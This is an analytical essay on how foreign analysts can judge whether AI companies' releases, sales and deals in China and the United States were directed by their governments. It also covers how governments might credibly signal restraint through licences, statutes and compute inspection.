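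State shareholdings no longer clearly distinguish Chinese firms from American ones. The American government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list* relays a report that in June 2026 Trump was considering government stakes in leading American AI companies. If the government bought them, an analyst who treats a state shareholder as a sign of state direction would have to suspect that the American labs were state-directed too.

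The Chinese government has a stronger hold on its companies than the American government has on its own, but this justifies only a modest difference in how foreigners read the two countries' firms. In the opening calculation, which uses invented figures, an observer starts by putting the chance of hostile intent at 0.30. If Beijing decides three in ten of its companies' releases and Washington decides one in ten, a powerful Chinese release should raise the observer's estimate to 0.37, and an American one to 0.32. If the observer assumes that Beijing decides every release, the estimate after a Chinese release rises to 0.63. Most of that increase comes from the assumption, which better evidence of party committees would not justify.

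Outsiders are also much less certain about how often Beijing intervenes than about how often Washington does. The public knows how the Pentagon reasoned about WuXi and how it bargained with Anthropic because judges in American lawsuits made officials explain themselves. Chinese companies can rarely force such disclosures from their own government. An analyst should allow for more hidden direction in China but be less confident of any particular guess about it.

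### The legal tests

International lawyers have worked on a narrower version of this problem, which is when a state is legally responsible for someone else's actions. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001.

| Article | When an act counts as the state's | How an AI release would fare |
|---|---|---|
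| 4 | A state organ did it | A private lab is not a state organ, although a ministry that gives it orders is |
| 5 | The law gave the actor some governmental authority, and the actor was using it | Publishing a model is ordinary business |
| 8 | The actor was following the state's instructions, or the state directed or controlled the conduct | The release would count only with proof of an order, or of control over that release |
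| 11 | The state later acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own | Praise or general approval is not enough |

Article 8 matters most for companies, and the International Court of Justice has read it strictly. In Nicaragua (1986), the Court held that the United States was not responsible for the Contra rebels' abuses, although it had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, because nobody had proved that it controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. In Tadić (1999), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought overall control of an organised armed group was enough, but the International Court kept to its stricter test in 2007. The main case behind Article 11 is the Tehran hostages judgment of 1980, which held Iran responsible for the militants' occupation of the American embassy once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to keep the hostages.

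DeepSeek's release of R1 was not an act of the Chinese state under these tests. There is no public sign that the state instructed it, and Wang Yi's later enthusiasm fell well short of adopting the release as China's own. If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to support Huawei's chips in V4, that work could be attributed to China under Article 8, but the decision to publish the weights would not be. The US Commerce Department's letter was itself an act of state. Anthropic was following the letter's instruction when it excluded foreign users, but it made its own decision to shut out Americans. Even if a release met one of the tests, the state would be legally responsible only if the release also broke one of the state's international obligations, which publishing a model normally does not.

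An intelligence analyst should not wait for as much proof as a court requires. A court may dismiss a claim because nobody can show that the government gave an order, but an analyst estimating intentions can still use a one-in-ten chance that it did. The legal tests are useful to the analyst mainly because they apply to a particular act, whereas a close association is enough to put a company on the Pentagon's list. The list can help American buyers avoid companies that Beijing might one day compel, but analysts should not use it to work out which releases Beijing has ordered.

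### How attribution feeds the rivalry

Treating companies as agents of the state can also make the rivalry worse. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022), in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, describe a new kind of security dilemma, a spiral in which one state's precautions look threatening to another. China and its rivals increasingly involve their companies in security and intelligence work. When one government cuts economic ties in the name of national security, the other sees more reason to do the same. Pearson and colleagues note that in three years the European Commission went from calling Chinese companies' business in developed democracies a "reciprocal benefit" to treating it as a major security liability.

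They argue that changes in how the Chinese Communist Party runs the economy set off the spiral, though foreign misperception contributed to it. If they are right, correcting misperceptions in Washington would not be enough to stop it.

WuXi's case suggests how a listing might add to the spiral. About 70 per cent of its revenue in 2025 came from American customers, and most of its directors and executive managers were American citizens. Within weeks of the listing, customers had cancelled contracts or moved work elsewhere, and Boasberg thought they were unlikely to return. Alibaba dismissed dozens of its Washington lobbyists after its own listing, according to a source cited by Baptista and Chen. Companies that lose American business and contacts risk less by moving closer to Beijing. There is little evidence so far that companies are making that move, and WuXi chose to fight in an American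 court instead.

American companies could come under the same pressure. Geopolitechs reads China's purchasing ban as a warning that American companies outside the defence industry could be next. If Beijing extended the ban to American cloud or AI companies, those companies would probably ask Washington for protection, which would give Chinese planners somewhat more reason to treat them as part of the American state.

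## Telling state-directed moves from commercial ones

Beijing controls its companies more tightly than Washington does, but a foreign analyst still has to judge each release, sale or delay on its own evidence. An act counts as state-directed if the company would not have done it, or would have done it differently, without instruction or pressure from its government. In 2026 Beijing made Meta give up Manus, a start-up Meta had already bought. Hardly anyone disputes that Beijing made that decision, so the case is an example of open state direction.

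### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its Chinese founders took money from the American investor Benchmark, came under political pressure in Washington over the investment, and moved the company to Singapore in mid-2025. That December, when its yearly revenue was above $100 million, they sold it to Meta for an estimated $2–3 billion, according to Caixin Global's *China Arms Itself With New Legal Tools to Scrutinize Overseas Investment* (2026).

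Chinese regulators began looking at the deal almost at once. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that in March the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Its one-line statement, quoted in Crellin (2026), *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny noticed that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any legal entity, as if to reach the Chinese business behind the Singapore paperwork.

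Manus cancelled the deal in August, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026), and its founders took charge again on 1 September. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) ("Manus formally resumes independent operation") reports that Tencent, ZhenFund, HongShan and other former shareholders bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion. Investors do not normally reverse a profitable sale eight months after making it.

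Lawyers disagreed about which law Beijing had used to block the Meta-Manus deal. Kenneth Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, pointed to 2021 rules on reviewing foreign investments, while Caixin Global thought the Foreign Trade Law more likely. Premier Li Qiang signed new regulations on outbound investment on 5 May, eight days after the order, and they took effect on 1 July. Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) calls them the first comprehensive legal basis for making companies undo completed overseas deals. They also forbid companies to move controlled technology abroad by posting staff or giving training, and offenders can lose the right to invest overseas for up to three years, according to the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. But the regulations do not specify which deals the government would block on security grounds, as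 The Jerusalem Post points out, so founders cannot be sure whether they will be allowed to sell to a foreign buyer.

Knowing who made the decision doesn't establish why they made it. Zhou suggests that Beijing worried about losing technology and data, disliked an apparent attempt to escape its rules, and did not want a leading AI company to strengthen an American rival. A government that wanted to dominate others through AI would have all of these worries, but so would one that only feared falling behind. Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) interprets the order as a message to American investors to stay away from Chinese AI companies, which is consistent with either motive.

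### Evidence worth looking for

Evidence of direction is useful to the extent that it would be more likely if the state had directed the act than if the company had acted alone. Statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, however suggestive it feels. Seven kinds of evidence should have ratios well away from 1:

- A documented instruction is the best evidence, because officials seldom bother to order what companies are doing already. It isn't quite proof. Sometimes they do order what was about to happen, and a report that relies on unnamed sources may be wrong.
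- A commercial sacrifice with no other explanation is strong evidence, because companies left alone avoid losses. The hard part is ruling out other explanations. Giving away a model can win users, and a company may turn down money on principle, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.
- Several rivals moving at once is strong evidence if each would have gained by breaking ranks. When one company stops buying good chips, its competitors would normally be glad to take them.
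- State money counts if payment depends on the act. Tax breaks and general research grants reach companies whatever they decide to publish.
- Official foreknowledge is most useful when it is missing. Officials cannot direct an act they know nothing about, so signs that it surprised them nearly rule direction out, while signs that they knew show only that they had a chance to object.
- Punishment for refusal shows that the government wanted something the company did not. The refusal itself was plainly not directed, but the company's later obedience is harder to take for free choice.
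- Contracts and procurement notices record what officials asked for and when. One that names the act and predates it is strong evidence, while an order for a finished product shows only that the government is a customer.

Rivals also move together because they copy one another. Within months of DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all turned to open releases, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had spoken against open source, began to publish models. Baidu had a commercial reason for a change that could look like an order from Beijing, since free models bring developers to its chips and programming tools. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* describes a similar wave in August 2026 that included Meta, which released one open-weight model and promised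 the weights of another. Beijing cannot have instructed Meta, so competition must explain at least part of the wave.

Officials' advance knowledge of a release is about to become a less useful sign of state direction in China. The draft export controls published on 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax's registration reportedly covers some models it has not yet released. If other developers follow, officials will know about most Chinese releases beforehand through routine registration. The release of a large unregistered model would then be more notable than that of a registered one.

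The news also changed a little in translation. The Chinese text in Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) says the companies completed registration formalities. In English, AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) says they won state approval. The English wording makes it easier to mistake a formality for an endorsement.

### Evidence that looks better than it is

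People read too much into timing near a state event, partly because there are so many state events. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) noted that the Manus order came weeks before a high-profile summit. But the order also came four months after the deal, and Zhou sets out a review process that can take 105 working days even without an extension. The review schedule could therefore explain the timing, even if the order was not meant as a message to President Trump. Timing is even weaker evidence for product launches, since a company wants an audience and state events provide one.

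Patriotic language from a firm, like OpenAI's about Stargate, and official praise after a success, like Beijing's for DeepSeek, are weak evidence of state direction because both are almost as likely without it.

An analyst can reasonably start with a higher probability of state direction for a Chinese release than for an American one, because Beijing intervenes more. If he then treats the company's nationality as further evidence of direction, he counts the same fact twice.

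### An example with numbers

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance, or odds of one to four (0.25), that a government directed a release. He multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence, then converts the result back into a probability. The ratios here are invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
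| Starting point | | 0.25 | 20% |
| The release came just before a state event | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| The company had a sufficient commercial motive | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 16% |
| A documented instruction turns up | 10 | 1.875 | 65% |

Before the document turns up, the suspicious timing and the ordinary motive leave his odds slightly lower than when he began. The motive only halves the odds because a clever outsider can find a plausible commercial motive for almost anything, including acts that a government ordered. The ratio of 10 suits a credible press report of an instruction. A letter that the government confirms, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, warrants a much higher ratio.

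Multiplying is valid only when each piece of evidence adds information that the others don't. Suppose the analyst also learns that officials knew of the release beforehand, and gives this a ratio of 4. Multiplying again would raise his estimate from 65 to 88 per cent. But officials who issue an instruction already know about the release, so if he trusts the document, he learns nothing new from their foreknowledge and should stay at 65.

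Weak evidence is more likely to be double-counted because there is so much of it. For example, a company might launch a model beside a state conference, promote it in patriotic language and receive a minister's praise the next day. If each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of state direction, counting them separately would raise an analyst's estimate from 20 per cent to 46. But all three may follow from one marketing decision to launch at the conference, in which case their combined ratio is 1.5 and the estimate should be 27 per cent.

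### The cases side by side

| Act | Best evidence of direction | Main evidence against | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors buy Manus back from Meta | Published order; founders barred from leaving China | None | Beijing directed it |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter confirmed by an official; lost sales | It chose to shut out Americans too | Washington directed most of it |
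| Chinese companies hold back from buying Nvidia's chips | Reported instructions; customs checks; rivals stopped together | Some had reason to prefer Chinese suppliers | Beijing almost certainly directed it |
| DeepSeek adapts V4 to Huawei's chips | Reported instruction | American supply was unreliable | Could be either |
| Nvidia rehires Jensen Huang | Trump's public call; official assurances | Investors wanted him back | Could be either |
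| OpenAI pauses training in September 2026 | A costly halt | A model had reached the internet; no known request | OpenAI's decision |
| OpenAI releases gpt-oss | Patriotic language; timing | Announced almost four months before the White House plan | OpenAI's decision |
| Companies launch Stargate | Trump's announcement | Work had begun; no federal money | The companies' decision |
| DeepSeek releases R1 | Timing; later praise | Private money; officials apparently surprised | DeepSeek's decision |
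| Moonshot launches Kimi K3 | Timing | Planned share sale; usual release schedule | Moonshot's decision |

In each case where state direction is clear, a government stopped something. None involved a government making a company publish a model, though R1 and K3 caused more alarm abroad than most of the other cases. Governments may rarely order releases, but bans are also much easier to see, because a deal collapses or a product disappears, whereas an ordered release would look like any other launch. The table is therefore fairly good evidence about R1, where there are positive signs that officials did not expect the release, but poor evidence about how often governments order releases.

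### Leaders and intelligence services look at different things

Even with an agreed list, different parts of a government may look at different items. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. They covered British judgements of Nazi Germany, and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She found that leaders focused on vivid evidence, above all their impressions of people they had met, while intelligence services reasoned from things they had spent years counting, such as missiles and divisions.

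Leaders also disagreed about acts that should, in theory, be hard to fake. Carter left his June 1979 meeting with Leonid Brezhnev believing that they understood each other. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, he took it partly as a personal betrayal and concluded that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, thought the invasion was an aberration with mainly defensive motives. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA, later said that when he briefed Carter, he had to allow that the president, who had just met Brezhnev, might understand him better.

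Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judge a rival's aims, not how they decide who was behind a company's act, and all her observers were in Western democracies because other archives were too thin. If the habits she found carry over to AI, they would draw attention to the wrong evidence. A president would remember the founder in the front row or the chief executive at dinner. His intelligence agencies would count chips and compare benchmark scores, which measure what a rival could do but are weak evidence of who decided to do it. The best evidence for telling state direction from commercial choice is mostly dull paperwork, such as registration filings, contract dates and the minutes of a company's decision to start training. Officials could protect themselves a little by agreeing before a release how much weight to give each kind of evidence, because that is harder to do honestly after they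 have seen a striking photograph.

### What the indicators can miss

Because state instructions can be secret, finding none is weaker evidence against state direction in countries where they rarely become public. Suppose half of all American instructions to AI companies eventually become public but only one in ten Chinese ones do. An analyst who starts with a 20 per cent probability that the state instructed a company, and then finds no instruction, should lower it to 11 per cent for an American company but only to 18 per cent for a Chinese one. American requests do seem to become public. According to a headline in The Information, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model over security concerns, and Anthropic itself told its customers about the June letter.

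Scholars call it anticipatory obedience when a company does what it thinks the government wants before anybody asks, as DeepSeek might now do. The clearest testimony comes from an unnamed founder of a Chinese AI start-up quoted in 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a report on the October registrations. He said that until the draft rules appeared, companies had to judge the limits for themselves, and many did business overseas cautiously to avoid risk. He was talking about sales abroad, and he is a single source in an article that welcomes the new procedure. But the registrations also point to anticipatory obedience, unless they were made under an older procedure, because DeepSeek and MiniMax completed them within a week of the draft, while the ministries were still inviting comments on it.

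The Manus order will probably produce more of this restraint. Bloomberg expected it to chill China's AI sector. If no Chinese founder tries to sell to an American company in the next few years, outsiders will see no instruction or punishment, and the absence of deals will look like a lack of interest. Even if analysts detect such restraint, it shows only what founders believe Beijing wants, and founders may be wrong, as provincial officials often are. One way to detect it is to watch what happens when a government makes its wishes clearer. Companies that had been holding back will move quickly although the market hasn't changed. The founder expects this to happen, with more developers registering their models and going abroad now that two large ones have done so.

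A government might also work through a company so that it can deny responsibility, choosing an act with an obvious commercial motive. An analyst who looked only for commercial sacrifices would miss it. But the better the commercial cover, the more likely it is that the company would have done the same thing unasked, in which case the government has changed nothing. A state has more scope to exert hidden influence over details, such as the date of a release, the terms of its licence, or which version goes abroad. A company that suddenly changes one of these, against its own earlier announcements and without a business reason, deserves a closer look than one that merely launches a powerful model.

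## Whether a government can send a credible signal when firms hold the frontier

Suppose an American president wants to convince Beijing that the United States does not mean to dominate China, and promises that no American developer will train a model above a stated size for a year. Because the government has no such training runs of its own, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies would have to keep the promise, and Beijing would judge it by those companies' actions. A Chinese leader who made the same promise would depend on companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

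Pessimists expect a rival to judge a government by what its companies do, whatever the government says. More hopeful people think a government can gain a rival's trust by binding its companies, or that companies it does not control can vouch for it. Others believe a rival would trust only a project run by a government, or by several governments together.

### Words and acts in the Berlin crisis

The pessimists' best argument is that governments own little of the technology. Egan, Michaels and Withers report in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that the United States houses about three quarters of the world's computing power for AI, and that private companies own almost 94 per cent of it. They expect the voluntary arrangements through which labs tell the government about their models to become inadequate as labs have more to lose by being open. A president who made a promise to Beijing might therefore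 not know whether the companies were keeping it. Beijing would also have to weigh that one statement against a year of the companies' launches, fundraising and interviews.

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied which signals got through this kind of noise during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union was trying to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. They collected more than 18,000 documents: State Department cables reporting what Soviet officials said in private, CIA translations of public Soviet statements, and internal White House papers. They labeled about 1,900 short passages by hand for Soviet willingness to use force or, in the White House papers, American worry about it, then trained a statistical model to classify the other 35,000. From newspaper reports they listed 91 hostile acts, 81 of which involved stopping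 or detaining military convoys and transports. They compared the weekly counts to see which signals coincided with more worry in the White House.

Each additional hostile act immediately raised the number of White House papers expressing worry by about 5 per cent of the weekly average, and by 12 to 16 per cent in the long run. A private threat from a senior Soviet official had about half the effect of an act. Katagiri and Min could not distinguish the effect of public threats from zero. They think public statements get lost because there are so many and because they must serve several audiences at once.

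The evidence from the Berlin crisis supports the pessimists' doubts about words. A presidential speech about restraint is the kind of statement that did least to convey intentions then, though quiet talks between senior officials, like those that led to the incident channel, may do more. But actions did convey intentions, and a government can still act in its own name when companies hold the frontier, as Washington did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. This is the main objection to the pessimists' view.

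But the Berlin evidence may not apply to reassurance. All 91 acts were hostile, and Katagiri and Min measured how threatened Americans felt, so a friendly act might make less of an impression. Washington also knew that a government, not a private company, had stopped the convoys. Foreign leaders can misread even a government's own act. When Richard Nixon put American forces on high alert in October 1973 to show resolve, many Soviet leaders thought he was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Foreigners could likewise think an order against an American lab stemmed from a domestic quarrel, as some Americans suspected in June.

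### What control over companies adds

If a government can bind its companies, their conduct is evidence of whether its promises are sincere. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing initially sees a 50 per cent chance that an American promise is sincere, then watches whether American companies keep it.

| Government's control | Companies comply if the promise is sincere | Companies comply if it is not | Belief after compliance | Belief after a breach |
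|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| Weak | 55% | 40% | 58% | 43% |

With strong control, the chance that the promise is sincere and the companies comply is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. The chance that it is insincere and they comply anyway, perhaps because they had no large training run planned, is 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.20. If Beijing sees them comply, it should put the probability that the promise is sincere at 0.475 ÷ 0.675, or about 70 per cent. If it sees a breach, it should put that probability at 0.025 ÷ 0.325, or about 8 per cent. Putting 0.55 in place of 0.95 gives the figures for weak control.

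Weak control hurts a sincere government, because its companies break its promise 45 per cent of the time, but it helps an insincere one. After a breach, officials can say that a company acted without permission, and Beijing has to take the excuse seriously because it would often be true. Beijing's belief that the government is sincere is 63 percentage points higher after compliance than after a breach under strong control, but only 15 points higher under weak control. A government with so little to lose barely has its hands tied, in Fearon's terms, and could make the promise freely and then quietly encourage a company to break it.

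Waiting to see whether companies keep several promises is a poor substitute for government control over them. If the companies kept three promises under weak control, Beijing's belief that the government is sincere would reach 72 per cent, about the same as after one kept promise under strong control. But even a sincere government would have only a one in six chance of all three being kept.

The main objection to relying on control is that a government able to keep its promise now may not want to keep it later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A government that expected AI to give it overwhelming power would willingly obey limits until then, to avoid provoking an attack. If companies complied 95 per cent of the time whether or not their government was sincere, their compliance would leave Beijing's belief in its sincerity at 50 per cent. Patell and Guest add that leaders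 and their aims change, so even a sincere president cannot guarantee what the next one will do.

The power shift problem shrinks when the promise limits something an aggressor needs immediately. If an insincere government would let its companies comply only 10 per cent of the time, because the limit would deny it the AI it wanted, seeing them comply would raise Beijing's belief that the government is sincere to 90 per cent. A cap on training is more likely to have this effect than a promise about how to use finished models.

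A government could also use escrow, in which another party holds an asset that the government forfeits if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, knowing the host could seize them. Because companies own most American chips, the government would have to persuade or compel them to put their chips at risk. Patell and Guest also concede that a stake that looks huge today might seem trivial to a state with powerful AI.

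Control also has a drawback, which Beijing already faces. A government that can stop any training run can usually order one too, so a rival will hold it responsible for its companies' alarming acts as well as their cautious ones.

### Companies as witnesses

Companies that a government does not control might still help it as witnesses. *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998) models a crisis in which a government can threaten force and an opposition party declares whether it supports the threat. The opposition wants to win the next election, so it objects if it expects a war to be unpopular, and the foreign rival learns that the government may not follow through. If the opposition expects an easy success, it backs the threat so that the government does not get all the credit, and the rival learns that the threat is probably real. The support is believable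 because it comes from a party that competes with the government for votes.

Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* offers some historical evidence that an open opposition makes bluffing riskier. It uses data on roughly 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984, and estimates that becoming a democracy makes a state a third to a half less likely to start a crisis.

A suspicious official in Beijing would be right to doubt that an AI company's support confirms a promise of restraint in the same way, even when the company would profit from racing and so has interests contrary to the promise. In Schultz's model, the opposition backs a threat when it expects the government to have good reason to carry it out. A company might back a cap on training because it expected the government *not* to enforce it, since an empty promise would earn it some goodwill without restricting its training. The leading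 lab might even want a real cap, because a freeze would keep it in front.

Support for the cap would be more convincing from a company that was catching up, or from Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips under it. It would be more convincing still if the company had already cancelled an order or abandoned a planned model. Fierce lobbying against the cap may be better evidence than any endorsement, because companies seldom spend heavily to fight a rule they expect officials to ignore.

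Independent companies are more useful for exposing a false promise than for confirming a true one. If Washington exempted one lab or started a secret project, the other labs might notice researchers and chips disappearing and would have every reason to complain. Egan and colleagues want Congress to protect AI whistleblowers better so that American officials learn of dangers in time. Those protections would also give foreigners more confidence that a secret project would be exposed.

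Chinese companies can do much less to make Beijing's promises credible. Schultz argues that a rival learns more from support an opposition gives freely than from support a government routinely coerces. Moonshot could hardly denounce a promise Xi had made, so a rival would learn less from its praise.

*Opposition Politics and International Crises*, a response to Schultz's work, adds that an opposition can constrain a government directly if it controls resources the government needs. Companies that own almost all of the country's computing power control such resources. But Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms constrained the Pentagon only a little, because other companies were willing to take over the work.

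### Allowing a release and stopping one

A government can also send a signal by what it permits. China allowed anti-American protests in May 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but suppressed such protests in 2001, after an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that Beijing's handling of the protests affected what Americans believed about its resolve. Nationalist crowds can turn on their own government and are hard to disperse, so a government that lets them gather takes a risk and will find it harder to back down. Stopping them sends a credible signal of reassurance, according to NCUSCR (2014), an American committee on relations with China, in its summary of her later book.

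Beijing allows some nationalist protests and prevents others. Foreigners could learn from the protests it allowed because they had seen it stop some. *Powerful Patriots* (Weiss 2008), which draws on more than 100 interviews, argues that earlier explanations do not easily explain this pattern. They held that the government could not prevent the protests, that it stirred them up to distract the public, or that one faction was using them against another.

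The same condition applies to AI releases, and both governments have now shown that they can intervene. But letting a company publish a model is much less risky for a government than letting a crowd gather, since Moonshot's users were not going to march against the leadership. Allowing a release therefore reveals little about a government's resolve, and it is no sign of restraint either.

Stopping a release is costlier, since the country's companies lose sales and foreign users, so it looks more like dispersing a protest, the reassuring half of Weiss's argument. But unlike a dispersed crowd, a blocked model remains intact on the company's servers, where the government may be able to use it. Beijing feared something like this when Anthropic withheld Mythos. If the commerce ministry blocks a future DeepSeek model, Americans will have to ask whether the ministry was being careful or keeping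 a weapon to itself. Halting training avoids this problem because there is no finished model to keep.

### A public or joint project

Some proposals would take frontier training at least partly out of companies' hands. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would train the largest models together at heavily secured facilities. He thinks this could be more legitimate, safer and less adversarial than leaving the work to big technology companies or a single state. The best argument for such a project as a signal is that nobody could blame a company for a breach, because the governments would have made every decision. Their promises would therefore be backed by the strongest control in the calculation above.

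That clarity could just as easily frighten a rival. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high if the US government races to build advanced AI itself, and medium if private companies carry on with little government involvement. These ratings are their own judgements, and they work for an institute that favours an international halt, but the concern is reasonable. As in the opening calculation, an alarming release is much stronger evidence of a state's intentions once a rival knows that the state decided on it. The partners in Belfield's plan would be American allies, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. Until then, Beijing would see a rival coalition building the technology in secure facilities.

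A project that included China would be more reassuring, because Chinese engineers could see the work for themselves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a global project as one possible condition for ending a treaty that had limited AI development. Such a project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination, and if it succeeded, it could become powerful relative to any single member. If the treaty's limits could not end until a particular state joined the project, that state would gain considerable influence over how long they lasted. The project would also require two governments to already have much of the trust it was meant to build.

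Foreign inspectors could check some promises while the data centres stayed in private hands, so the claim that only a public or joint project could reassure a rival is also too strong.

### Ranking the means

The table puts first the means that best combine a firm hold on companies with visibility from abroad.

| Means | Hold on companies | What a rival can see | Nearest American example | Nearest Chinese example |
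|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by the rival | Strong if a law or licence sets the limit | Most, because its own people look | None | None |
| Statute | Strong while the state enforces it | The text, and sometimes court cases | Senate proposal for Congress to review chip licences | Published rules on overseas investment |
| Licence | Strong and immediate | What officials or the company disclose | The June 2026 order | Draft approval rules for AI exports |
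| Compute reporting | Weak, since it forbids nothing | Little, unless the government shares the reports | Biden-era reporting rules, since revoked | A compute threshold in a draft AI law |
| Contract | Weak, and only on the company that signs | Almost nothing | The Pentagon's terms with Anthropic | Any conditions on state money for DeepSeek |

Inspection lets a rival check whether a limit is working, though it imposes no limit itself. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a scheme in which states would ban training above a threshold, gather all but small groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, and let one another check compliance. If they did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch the chips off and have inspectors from rival countries confirm that they were off. That would convince almost anyone, but the states would also lose every other use of the chips.

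Promises about training are much easier to check than promises about finished models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. A government also cannot prove that it has deleted a model, because the trained parameters of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Even a training limit weakens with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

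In the United States, a statute is a better signal than a licence because a president cannot withdraw a statute alone and companies can sue if officials apply it unequally. The Commerce Department, by contrast, ended its June order within three weeks and has reversed its decisions on chips several times. The difference matters less in China, where a published law does little to bind the leadership. Foreigners would learn about as much from seeing Beijing refuse a licence when the refusal visibly hurt a Chinese company as they would from a law.

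A rule can also bind companies without signalling anything. Trump's voluntary scheme for reviewing new frontier models gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, the White House had still not published the details, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner (2026) called the scheme a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. If he is right, American labs face a real constraint whose details Beijing cannot see. Publishing the text would have few drawbacks and would let foreigners check later conduct against it.

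Compute reporting ranks low because it mainly informs the home government, but it could support the other means. Belfield proposes that companies notify their government before large training runs and that auditors receive anonymised reports from the biggest data centres. One method he describes is to send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about what it was computing. A government could share such a result with a rival more safely than a full record of its companies' activity.

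Contracts come last because a government can simply sign with somebody else, and foreigners seldom see the terms.

Military data centres are the hardest obstacle to inspection. Barnett warns that states may refuse to open them, although a rival needs to know that no large training run is hidden inside. A government can more easily admit foreign inspectors to a privately owned data centre, which contains trade secrets but usually fewer military ones. Moving frontier training to a secure public facility would lose that advantage.

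Rivals have built inspection tools together before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty on nuclear tests, while still competing in nuclear weapons. The United States and China could start by testing inspection tools at one commercial data centre in each country, where a failed test would reveal little.
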